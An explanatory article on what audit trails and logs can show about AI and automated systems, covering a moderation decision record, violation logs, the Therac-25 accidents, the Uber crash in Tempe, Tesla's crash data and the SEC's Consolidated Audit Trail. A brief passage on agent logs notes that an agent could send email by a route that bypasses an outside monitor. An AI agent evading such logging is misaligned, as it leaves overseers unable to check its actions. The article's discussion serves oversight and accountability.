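# Audit trails of AI decisions and violations: what logs can and cannot show about a system's behaviour

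## What an audit trail is and what it is asked to prove

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what a system did. An organisation keeps it so that someone else can later reconstruct the events, the rules and software versions in force, and who authorised them. Accountants, stock exchanges and aircraft makers relied on such records long before anyone kept them for artificial intelligence (AI). For an AI system, the record may cover decisions, such as taking down a post on a social network, or developers' choices in building the system, such as which data it learned from. It may also list violations, which are actions that break a stated rule. An action is a violation even if nothing recorded it as one, and this causes much of the difficulty with audit trails.

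### One removed post

The basic unit is the decision record, a single entry that holds the input, the action taken, the rule applied, the system version and the time. Suppose a social network's software takes down a user's picture, a still frame from a war film. A full decision record for the removal might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What a reviewer can answer with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Still frame, content number 48213 | What did the system act on? |
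| Model version | omni-moderation-2024-09-26 | Which software produced the score, and can someone run it again? |
| Rule | Violence policy, third edition, clause 2 | Which rule did the platform apply, in which wording? |
| Score | Violence, 0.86 | How strongly did the picture register as violent? |
| Threshold | 0.80 | Did the score cross the platform's line, and by how much? |
| Action | Post removed | What happened to the post? |
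| Reviewer | None | Did a person look at it first? |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:03:22 UTC | What had changed shortly before? |

The score in the table comes from a worked example in OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation of a free service that rates text and images between 0 and 1 in categories such as violence and harassment. The rest of the entry is illustrative, and some of its fields are easy to get wrong. In OpenAI's example, the model field holds only "omni-moderation-latest", a label for whichever version is current. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind that label and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration, so a reviewer who finds "latest" in an old entry cannot tell which version to run again. The table uses the dated name from OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). The threshold is just as important to record,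 because if the platform lowered it from 0.90 to 0.80 the day before, that change is why the post came down, and nobody could tell this from the score.

Official records can contain less than this. EU law requires a platform that restricts a user's content or account to explain why in a statement of reasons. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, a technical guide for platforms that file these statements in a public database, includes an example statement with fields for the facts, the rule, the dates and the degree of automation, but not for the model version, the score or the threshold.

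### Logs, trails, explanations and audits

A log is any machine-made list of events in time order, so it can contain much less than the table does. A line such as "post 48213 removed, 14:03:22" is enough. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the *audit log* entry describes a chronological record of system activities, while the fullest definition under *audit trail* requires a record sufficient for someone to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events from beginning to result. The example line doesn't meet that definition, because nobody could trace the rule or the version from it.

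An opinion piece from ISACA, an association of IT auditors, gives the example of a company's AI assistant that correctly answers a question about executive pay, using data the person asking had no right to see. The problem is how the assistant got the data. If the company stored only the question and the answer, it can show that the exchange took place, but not which data the assistant retrieved or whether an access check ran.

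An explanation is an account of why the system did what it did. The decision record above contains only a partial explanation, which is that the score exceeded the threshold. In an audit, a person or firm examines the system against some standard and uses the trail as one source of evidence, but a company can keep an excellent trail that nobody ever audits.

### Models, training and agents

What an audit trail can record depends on how AI systems work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines a model as a computer program, often created automatically by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as content filters and a user interface. During training, the learning stage, software runs examples through the model, compares the outputs with a target or gives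 them a reward (a number representing how good the output was), and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make better outputs more likely. No programmer wrote a line of code that gives this war film a score of 0.86, so tracing that behaviour to its origin requires a second kind of record, covering the data, human feedback and rewards used in training.

An AI agent plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. It may create files, act on the web or delegate work to other agents. An agent's run may contain hundreds of actions, whereas the removed post produces one decision record. The stored record of a run, called its transcript, contains the agent's messages, its commands, their outputs and sometimes its reasoning trace. The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. This text is also a model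 output, so even though it reads like an explanation, experiments are needed to test how accurately it describes how the model reached its decision.

### Accountability

Organisations usually cite accountability as their reason for keeping audit trails. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, audit office or superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes informal consequences, such as damage to a career, but requires that some consequence be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because an organisation can publish a great deal that no particular body scrutinises.

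A decision record supplies only part of what accountability requires. Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, divided the work into establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, judging conduct against standards, and sanctioning improper conduct. A decision record bears mainly on the facts. It can help assign responsibility if it names someone, but in the example the reviewer field is empty, and no one can fine or dismiss a model. The people responsible have to be identified from other entries in the trail, such as those recording who approved the model and who set the threshold at 0.80. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, therefore place approvals and waivers beside the technical events at every stage of a system's life. The power to demand the trail and act on it has to come from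 law, contract or management.

### From event to verdict

When the system removes the post, software records the removal in a log entry and stores it. Months later, a reviewer retrieves the entry, interprets its fields and judges whether the removal followed the rule. An error at any of these steps can undermine that judgment.

Capture can fail in two ways. The software may write no entry for an event it should have recorded, so the record lacks completeness. Or it may write a false entry, such as "post removed" when the deletion command failed and the picture stayed up, so the record lacks fidelity to what happened. In storage, the record loses integrity if anyone changes it after the software writes it. Engineers protect integrity by making storage tamper-evident, which lets a reader detect later changes but does not prevent them. Retrieval can also damage completeness, because a retention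 period has expired or a search has missed entries under an old content number. Interpretation fails when the reader misunderstands a field, such as one that gives the model's name as "latest".

An audit trail can be unaltered and still be incomplete. A common tamper-evident design is the hash chain, in which every entry carries a digital fingerprint that depends on the entry before it, so a later edit breaks the chain. The chain can't reveal an event that was never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test of this on an agent harness, the software that runs an agent. The experimenters injected 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's log of its own activity flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The test provides little evidence of how often real logs go wrong, but the reason the chain missed these faults doesn't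 depend on how many there were. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) reports a more general result by Zhao and colleagues, that a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing.

An audit trail therefore needs corroboration, which means checking its records against those that a different party or device produced. The second source has to be able to capture the events in question. An outside log of an agent's emails doesn't help if the agent can send mail by a route that bypasses it.

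Even if the record of the removed post is complete, unaltered and true, two questions remain. The first is why the system acted. The picture scored 0.86, but a reviewer cannot tell from the entry whether smoke, uniforms or a body on the ground produced that score. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that audit trails in general can verify the order of events without showing that one caused another. In their hypothetical example, a bank chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators can find the model version, settings and approvals in the trail, but the bank must still analyse logs and interview staff to find out why this customer got that advice.

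The other question is whether the action was right. OpenAI's violence category covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, so it includes a battle scene from a film. Whether a platform should remove the scene depends on the platform's own rule. If clause 2 exempts fiction, the removal was a mistake, even though the log records it accurately. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as automatic blocking decisions. The imaginary platform goes against that advice by removing pictures without a reviewer.

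### What an empty violation log means

A log of violations raises a further difficulty, because something first has to notice the violation. Set what happened against what the log holds, and there are four possibilities:

| | Violation recorded | No violation recorded |
|---|---|---|
| **Violation occurred** | Caught breach | Missed breach |
| **No violation occurred** | False alarm | Correct silence |

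The log records only the cases in the left-hand column, which a reader can sort into caught breaches and false alarms by re-examining the entries. Cases in the right-hand column leave no entries, so an empty violation log is equally consistent with a system that behaves well and with one that behaves badly but whose detector misses every violation.

Even when a log is not empty, its number of entries depends on the detector as well as on how many violations occurred. If a platform handles *N* posts, a share *v* of them break the rule, and the detector records a share *r* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the expected number of entries is *N*[*vr* + (1 − *v*)*f*]. On a platform with a million posts, 10,000 violations and no false alarms, a detector that finds 5% of the violations produces about 500 entries. A platform of the same size with one-twentieth as many violations,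 also with no false alarms, gets 500 entries if its detector finds all of them.

Claims that an agent always follows a rule are therefore easier to refute than to support. One example is the claim that a person approves every external email an agent sends. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, one authenticated email can refute this claim if a complete list of approvals contains no match for it. Supporting the claim requires independent records that would have shown any unapproved email.

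Detectors can also return a clean result for content they did not check. OpenAI's service checks for hate only in text, so if a developer submits a picture alone, it returns a hate score of zero whatever the picture contains. A separate field lists the kinds of input that each category's score applies to, and for hate in the war-film example that list is empty. If a platform stored the scores without this field, its log would not distinguish "not checked" from "nothing found". The service's accuracy also varies by category. In OpenAI's tests on text from 2024, a standard accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect ranged from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The comparison is rough because the measure also depends on how common each category is in the test data, but the lack of a flag is probably better evidence that a text contains no sexual content than that it contains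 no threats.

Facebook's figures show how much recorded violations can differ from actual ones. Facebook (2021) reported that its systems found over 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user complained, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. The percentage covers only content that was removed, and Facebook acknowledged that it does not reveal what the company is missing. In early 2025 the company, now called Meta, limited its proactive searches to the most serious violations. Spam removals on Facebook then fell from 730 million in one quarter to 366 million in the next, and removals for hateful content reached their lowest level since 2018, as Engadget reported in *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). Meta had also loosened its hate speech rules, which may explain part of the second drop. Removal counts alone would have suggested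 that violations were falling, but over the same months the estimated share of views that went to violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09%.

That last estimate comes from a different kind of evidence, a sample of content views. Meta samples views whether or not anything flagged the content, and reviewers label each one as violating or not. Prevalence is the share that violates. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a similar system at Pinterest, in which an AI model does the labelling. In the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook was 0.20–0.21%, or about 20 views in every 10,000, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The same report put enforcement precision on Facebook at about 91%. If precision has its usual meaning of the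 share of enforcement actions that were correct, about one action in eleven was a false alarm.

These numbers do not correspond exactly to the four cells. Prevalence counts views, so a post seen by a million people counts a million times as much as a post seen by one. It also includes content that Meta caught only after people had seen it (Facebook, 2019). The labels are also a record, with their own fidelity problems. Measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to changes in how Meta trained its reviewers and organised their work, which altered how they labelled the samples.

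## Safety-critical machines: the Therac-25, flight recorders and the Uber crash in Tempe

Instrument readings can be wrong, as reviewers' labels can, and the consequences are worse when a machine can injure people. Eleven hospitals and clinics in the US and Canada had a Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines massively overdosed patients in six known accidents. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They had to rely on these sources because, as Leveson later noted in *Medical Devices*, nobody ever officially investigated the accidents.

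### An overdose displayed as an underdose

The Therac-25 had two treatment modes. In electron mode, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam about 100 times stronger hit a target that converted it into X-rays, and a filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. The danger was that the beam could be set for one mode while the turntable was set for the other.

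On 21 March 1986, at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler, an operator was preparing to treat a man with 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) of electrons. She typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, changed it to "e", and pressed return through the remaining fields. The console displayed "verified" and "beam ready". When she turned the beam on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", and the dose display showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt a burning shock at the first attempt and was getting up when the second one hit him. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator didn't know he was hurt until he pounded on the door. He died five months later. According to Leveson and Turner, simulations after the accident gave possible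 doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to an area about 1 cm across.

Two faults produced the misleading display. The first was in the software. Setting the magnets took about 8 seconds, and if the operator finished a correction in that time, the routine that set the beam missed it. The routine that moved the turntable did act on the correction, so the machine fired a beam of X-ray strength with the turntable in the electron position.

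The second fault was in the dose measurement. The machine used ion chambers, which detect radiation by the electric charge it frees in a gas. This beam was so intense that the chambers saturated, or passed the limit of what they could measure, and gave a low reading, which the console displayed correctly. If the machine had kept an audit trail, the trail would also have contained "6 units", and a tamper-evident design would only have preserved the error. Eight months earlier, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the console had shown "no dose" after each of five attempts, while the patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

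The patient's account was better evidence than the display, but staff had little reason to think so. Two AECL engineers tested the Tyler machine for a day, could not reproduce Malfunction 54, and reportedly told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, and they eventually found that the fault appeared only when she edited quickly. His first measurement of the dose, about 804 rads, was too low because his ion chamber had saturated. After adjusting the equipment he put the dose at over 4,000 rads, and AECL later measured 25,000 on its own machine.

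### Why the audit trail has to come first

An audit trail that recorded more than the dose could still have helped at Tyler. A timestamped record of keystrokes, beam settings and turntable position would have shown the mismatch between beam and turntable, whatever the dose display read. Without one, Hager had to rely on the operator's memory, which was fortunately very good.

Leveson and Turner argue for keeping such records because engineers can always attribute a software error to a brief hardware failure when the software reads sensors and controls physical parts. Without saved information about the machine's internal state, nobody can tell whether a sensor gave a wrong reading, the software sent a wrong command or a part malfunctioned. After the Hamilton accident, AECL wrongly suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position, although it could not reproduce the failure. It modified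 the design and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed strange burns a few months later, the hospital's staff cited that figure as a reason for ruling out an overdose, which delayed the correct diagnosis.

The Therac-25 could print treatment data, but the printing feature was disabled at the clinic in Marietta, Georgia, when the first accident happened there. Another routine captured selected values at the end of each treatment, which would not have shown the order of the operator's edits. In March 1987 the machine's users asked AECL for a printed audit trail, but the company's quality assurance manager replied that memory limitations ruled it out. The case illustrates why Leveson and Turner list audit trails among the things engineers should design into software from the beginning. They also want companies to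 record the reasons for design decisions, so that nobody later undoes a safeguard without realising what it was for.

An audit trail would have shortened the diagnosis of the Therac-25's software error, but the first patient would still have been burned. The older Therac-20 contained the same error and harmed nobody, because separate hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the error only blew the Therac-20's fuses and tripped its breakers.

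### Flight recorders and Air India 171

In aviation, the recorder is separate from the system it records. An airliner carries a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder, sometimes in one unit, built to survive impact and fire. Regulations set the minimum list of measurements, so the manufacturer does not choose which ones to keep. In the US, the list for newly built airliners has at least 88 items, including time, altitude, airspeed and heading. After a crash, state investigators take custody of the recorders and read them.

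Under international rules, the investigating body's sole objective is to prevent further accidents, and it does not apportion blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) likewise does not assign fault in road crashes, and US law keeps its reports out of evidence in civil suits for damages, as the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains. The aim is a candid account of what went wrong. Courts and regulators decide on sanctions separately.

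The Air India 171 crash shows how much investigators can learn from these arrangements. On 12 June 2025 the Boeing 787 took off from Ahmedabad for London and crashed about half a minute later, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. A month later India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published a preliminary report. Its central finding was that the two switches controlling the engines' fuel had moved to "cutoff" moments before the crash (Rose and Lewis, 2025, *Preliminary report says fuel switches were cut off before Air India*). They moved one second apart (Aviation News, *Engine fuel switches cut off before Air India crash, preliminary report finds*). Both went back to "run" 10 to 14 seconds later (Financial Times, *Fuel to Air India 171’s engines was cut off*), but by then the engines had lost thrust.

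Closed-circuit television footage supports this part of the record. It showed that an emergency turbine had deployed almost immediately after take-off, which indicates a loss of engine power, according to Dawn's *Air India crash report shows pilot confusion over engine switch movement*. The camera was independent of the aircraft and its recorders, so the footage corroborates the loss of power, but it does not show what moved the switches.

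The preliminary report left that question open. On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other denies doing so. If a pilot moved the switches, investigators could not tell from the data alone whether he did it deliberately or by mistake. They also had to consider the switches themselves. In 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration had warned that the locking feature on such switches might disengage, though it did not classify the problem as an unsafe condition. Air India told investigators it had not carried out the suggested inspections, according to Fortune (2025).

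No final report had appeared by the end of July 2026. In June, AVweb's *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* attributed the delay to continuing analysis of the engines. On 30 July the Indian government told Parliament that the switches had no defect, according to an aviation blog, MiGFlug's *Air India’s Fuel Switch Passed Every Test* (2026). If that is correct, a mechanical explanation is less likely, but the finding doesn't establish who moved the switches or why. A cockpit camera might have recorded a hand moving them, though investigators would still need other evidence of intention. The NTSB has long recommended such cameras, and pilots' unions have opposed them, partly because of privacy.

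### Tempe, second by second

The record of the Uber crash includes how the software classified the objects around the car, which is not on a flight recorder's list. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted with an experimental self-driving system. On the evening of 18 March 2018 it was following a test route in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 pm the car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

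The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It assigned each object a class, such as vehicle or bicycle, and predicted its path. From this data the NTSB drew up a timeline, given here in shortened form:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Woman classified as | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
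| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Travelling along the next lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
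| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds and system starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No new entry | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The changing labels mattered because ATG's software was designed to discard an object's earlier positions, which it needed to predict the object's path, whenever the object's class changed. It treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle that kept its label would follow its lane. Neither prediction fits a person walking across the road. The system could predict a crossing for someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, but it never classified the woman as one, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It therefore tracked her for more than four seconds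 without predicting that she would enter the car's path.

A second design choice took effect once the system recognised the emergency. ATG had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², which could build up at no more than 5 m/s³. If avoiding a crash required exceeding either limit, the system held off braking for one second, without alerting the operator, to check for a false alarm or let the operator take over. It then braked up to the limits only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have softened the impact.

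The recorded data allow a rough estimate of how much the one-second delay affected the impact speed. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact within ATG's limits, it would have lost about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or 8 mph, and hit the woman at about 35 mph instead of 39. By this estimate, the earlier prediction errors mattered much more than the delay. ATG's own simulation supports this. The company calculated that, with its September 2018 software, the car would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her. By then ATG was keeping an object's tracking history when its class changed, and it later removed the braking delay.

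### What the car's log left out

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip because the software was working as ATG had designed it, and a fault log does not record design flaws. The log also did not show why braking was delayed. ATG told investigators that it had been worried about false alarms. Nor did the log show what a different design could have achieved. Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever ATG's system was driving, so Volvo's recording module held no data on it. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre's track test with a crash dummy gave broadly similar results.

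No single record was enough to establish what the operator had been doing, so investigators needed several. She told them that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she was using the system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction for the last 19 minutes. Video from a camera facing her showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and for about five of the last six seconds. The phone was out of the camera's view. Police obtained records from streaming companies showing that her account had played a television programme continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 pm.

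The video from the forward camera was less reliable. Investigators found the street considerably brighter than it looked in the recording. The woman becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before impact, but when police drove the same car towards an officer standing with a bicycle near the woman's path four nights later, the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. Anyone who relied on the video alone would have underestimated how early an attentive operator could have seen the woman and reacted.

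The management failures were even harder to see in the car's log. ATG had gone from two operators per car to one a few months earlier, and it had no dedicated safety manager. It could check operators' behaviour by watching video from the inward-facing cameras, but it rarely did, and it could not document how often because it kept only the records that noted an infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. Without the number of checks, nobody can tell from that figure whether violations were rare or widespread. The operator in Tempe had a clean disciplinary record and had driven the route 73 times. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at ATG had ever reviewed her video.

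The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors the poor risk assessment at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to address automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The log of the last six seconds before the crash is not enough to support any of those findings about the company.

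### Which recorder rules apply in 2026

Uber supplied the NTSB with the driving data and a playback of it. Data from Volvo's separate modules matched ATG's record of the car's motion, but only ATG's system had recorded the classifications. No Arizona rule required ATG to keep them. The governor's executive order of 1 March 2018, issued less than three weeks before the crash, required companies testing with a person in the car to follow federal and state law and the state transport department's rules, but set no other safety requirements for them.

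Recorder rules have become stricter since then, but they still vary widely. The US federal regulation known as Part 563 specifies what an event data recorder must store if a manufacturer chooses to fit one. The list includes speed, braking and seat belts, but not what an automated system perceived. An amendment adopted in December 2024 lengthens the recording before a crash from 5 to 20 seconds, with compliance due after 2026. California requires automated vehicles deployed to the public to store the automated system's sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision.

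EU law makes event data recorders compulsory in new cars. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping and applies in the EU and many other countries, requires an additional recorder for the automated system. This recorder stores events such as activation, requests for the driver to take over and emergency manoeuvres. An investigator could use it to learn whether a person or the system was driving, but the regulation does not require it to store the sequence of classifications that explained the Tempe crash.

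### Who can get at the data: Benavides v. Tesla

A complete record is useless to an investigator who cannot obtain it. On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S failed to stop at a T-junction in Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing near their parked vehicle. The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), he admitted that he was reaching for his dropped phone.

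Electrek (2025) reconstructed the history of the crash data from the trial transcript. Within about three minutes of the crash, the car packed sensor video and other data into a single file, uploaded it to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy. Police and the plaintiffs repeatedly tried to obtain the data, but for years neither got it from Tesla. Eventually the plaintiffs hired forensic specialists, who recovered evidence from the car's Autopilot computer. Deleting a file often leaves its contents in memory until something overwrites them, so a skilled person may be able to retrieve them. The recovered material showed that Tesla had received the upload.

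Electrek describes Tesla's conduct as deliberate deception. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data was there, according to an Associated Press report carried in Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including punitive damages. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the main theories of defect were that Tesla failed to restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and did not adequately check drivers' attention. The missing data may have influenced the jury, but the verdict on the crash is not a finding that Tesla hid evidence.

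The recovered data still needed interpretation. According to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, a hacker working for the plaintiffs used it to make an annotated video of what he claimed Autopilot had detected and planned, including a path straight through Angulo's truck. He did not testify. Tesla later asked the court to throw out the verdict.

This route to the data is slow, expensive and easily closed off. According to The Spokesman-Review, the plaintiffs said that Tesla had offered them a confidential settlement and that they had turned down "a lot of money" to go to trial. If they had accepted, the public might never have learned about the upload. Air crash investigators can take the recorder and read it themselves, but in this case Tesla, the defendant, held the only known intact copy of the data. Outside investigators of an AI company can face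 the same problem when the company controls the logs.

### The ethical black box

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argue that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the system's internal state. Accident investigators would use the record to find out how and why a robot had caused harm. Winfield and Jirotka consider this necessary for assigning responsibility and earning public trust.

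Later work has produced research prototypes and a proposed format. In 2022 Winfield, Jirotka and two colleagues published a draft open standard for social robots, which interact with people in places such as homes and hospitals. It describes a device or software module that securely records what the robot sensed, what its motors did and which decisions its control software made. The draft was offered for discussion, and manufacturers were not obliged to follow it.

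One objection is privacy. A robot that helps an old person at home would have to record much of that person's daily life for its logs to be useful after an accident, and the camera pointed at Uber's operator shows how intrusive this can be. Encryption and short retention periods help, but a short period can also delete the records of what led to an injury if nobody notices the injury for weeks, as with the first Yakima patient.

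A second difficulty is that a record of internal states is informative only if a reader can interpret them. ATG's system produced labels such as "bicycle" and "stationary", which investigators could compare with the scene. A robot controlled by one large neural network may produce no such labels, and storing millions of its internal numbers would not replace them. Investigators could try to rerun the same model on the same inputs if someone had kept both. The proposal also depends on investigators with the legal power to seize a recorder and the expertise to read it, who exist for air crashes but not for most robots. A black box in a care robot would probably stay with the owner or the manufacturer, and either might have reasons to withhold it after an injury.

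## Financial markets: the Consolidated Audit Trail and how auditors test records

Regulators of the US stock market can demand records that investigators of a robot accident usually cannot. That power was not enough after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, because the records were spread across many exchanges and brokers in incompatible formats. That afternoon, the main share indices fell about 5% in five minutes and soon recovered. More than 300 shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) lost over 60% of their price, and some shares that had cost at least $30 moments earlier sold for a penny or less. Two agencies had to explain the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the share markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures (contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date).

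### Five months to reconstruct one afternoon

Many traders suspected that buyers had suddenly withdrawn, so people who wanted to sell immediately found nobody to trade with. To test this, the SEC's economists needed each share's order book, the list of offers to buy and sell waiting at each price. A list of completed trades was not enough because it leaves out offers that were withdrawn.

The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), which adopted the agency's rule for a new record, describes how staff first tried to use the audit trails that individual exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, already kept. Staff could combine these to show the trading in a particular share, but they could not rebuild the order books because they could not reliably tell when two entries described the same order or put events from different sources in the right sequence. They then bought or requested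 order book data from the four exchanges that could supply it and merged more than 5.3 billion records. The work took nearly five months, and the result covered an estimated 90% of the day's orders and trades.

The CFTC had an easier task because it was studying the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades on a single exchange. By early July it had analysed the contract's full order book. Offers to buy had been thinning out for most of the day and almost vanished as prices collapsed. Nobody could compare the two markets and establish that the E-mini fell before shares did until the SEC's staff had finished. The two agencies published preliminary findings on 18 May and their final report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

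That sequence rules out the theory that the trouble began in shares and spread to futures. It doesn't prove that the futures market caused the fall in shares, because a third factor could have affected both markets, one sooner than the other.

### What the Consolidated Audit Trail records

The SEC proposed a single record for the whole market 20 days after the crash and adopted the rule two years later. The rule requires the stock exchanges and FINRA to run the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) together. It follows every order in US shares and share options from entry to execution or cancellation. An imaginary order to buy 500 shares would produce entries like these:

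| Event | Who reports it | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| Customer places the order | Broker | Customer code, broker code, date and time, share, buy or sell, size, price limit, special instructions |
| Broker sends the order to an exchange | Broker | Order identifier, time, sender, recipient, terms of the order |
| Exchange receives the order | Exchange | The same details from the recipient's side |
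| Customer lowers the price limit | Broker and exchange | Time, changed terms, who gave the instruction |
| Exchange finds a seller for 200 shares | Exchange | Time, price, size, identifiers of both orders |
| Customer cancels the other 300 | Broker and exchange | Time, number of shares cancelled, who gave the instruction |

Each firm labels the order with its own number. The CAT's operator, a FINRA subsidiary, matches the sending firm's number with the receiving firm's at each step, then gives the whole chain a single identifier. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls this a "daisy chain". Firms must also synchronise their clocks, which addresses the sequencing problem of 2010.

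The second and third rows describe the same event, so regulators can check one against the other. FINRA's older audit trail shows why they need to. FINRA ran more than 150 automatic checks on every entry and sent back almost 425,000 faulty reports a day. These checks caught formatting errors and contradictions within one firm's reports, but checking one firm's report cannot reveal that another firm's is missing. Sometimes one firm reported sending an order that a second firm never reported receiving. FINRA's system marked such entries as unmatched, but neither firm had to correct them, so the record permanently contained a small number of events that nobody could reconcile. In April 2026 the SEC asked whether it should narrow two-sided reporting to save money, according to Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. Narrowing it would give regulators fewer chances to notice an omission.

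### Volume, cost and privacy

Under the plan that the SEC approved in 2016, the CAT was expected to take in 58 billion records a day. In 2024 it took in 154 trillion events, or about 610 billion per trading day. Much of the growth came from options, where computers constantly update their quotes. The median number of options quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. The SEC had estimated annual running costs of $55.8 million, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. After a series of cuts, the 2026 budget was about $156 million.

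The exchanges and brokers fought over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding arrangement, mainly because the agency had not adequately justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers. The SEC replaced it in March 2026 with a two-year arrangement that splits the audit trail's cost for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. Opponents challenged the new arrangement in court within days.

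The privacy dispute was about identifying customers. Regulators wanted to recognise one person trading through several brokers, because a manipulator can spread a scheme over many accounts. The original plan therefore called for names, birth dates and social security numbers. Critics objected to a government database of everyone's investments. FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection* quotes SEC commissioner Hester Peirce defending people's right to take part in the market unwatched unless someone suspects them of wrongdoing. The SEC dropped the most sensitive items in 2020 and the rest in steps, ending in January 2026. Regulators now see a code that stays the same for each customer across brokers, and they must ask a broker for the customer's name.

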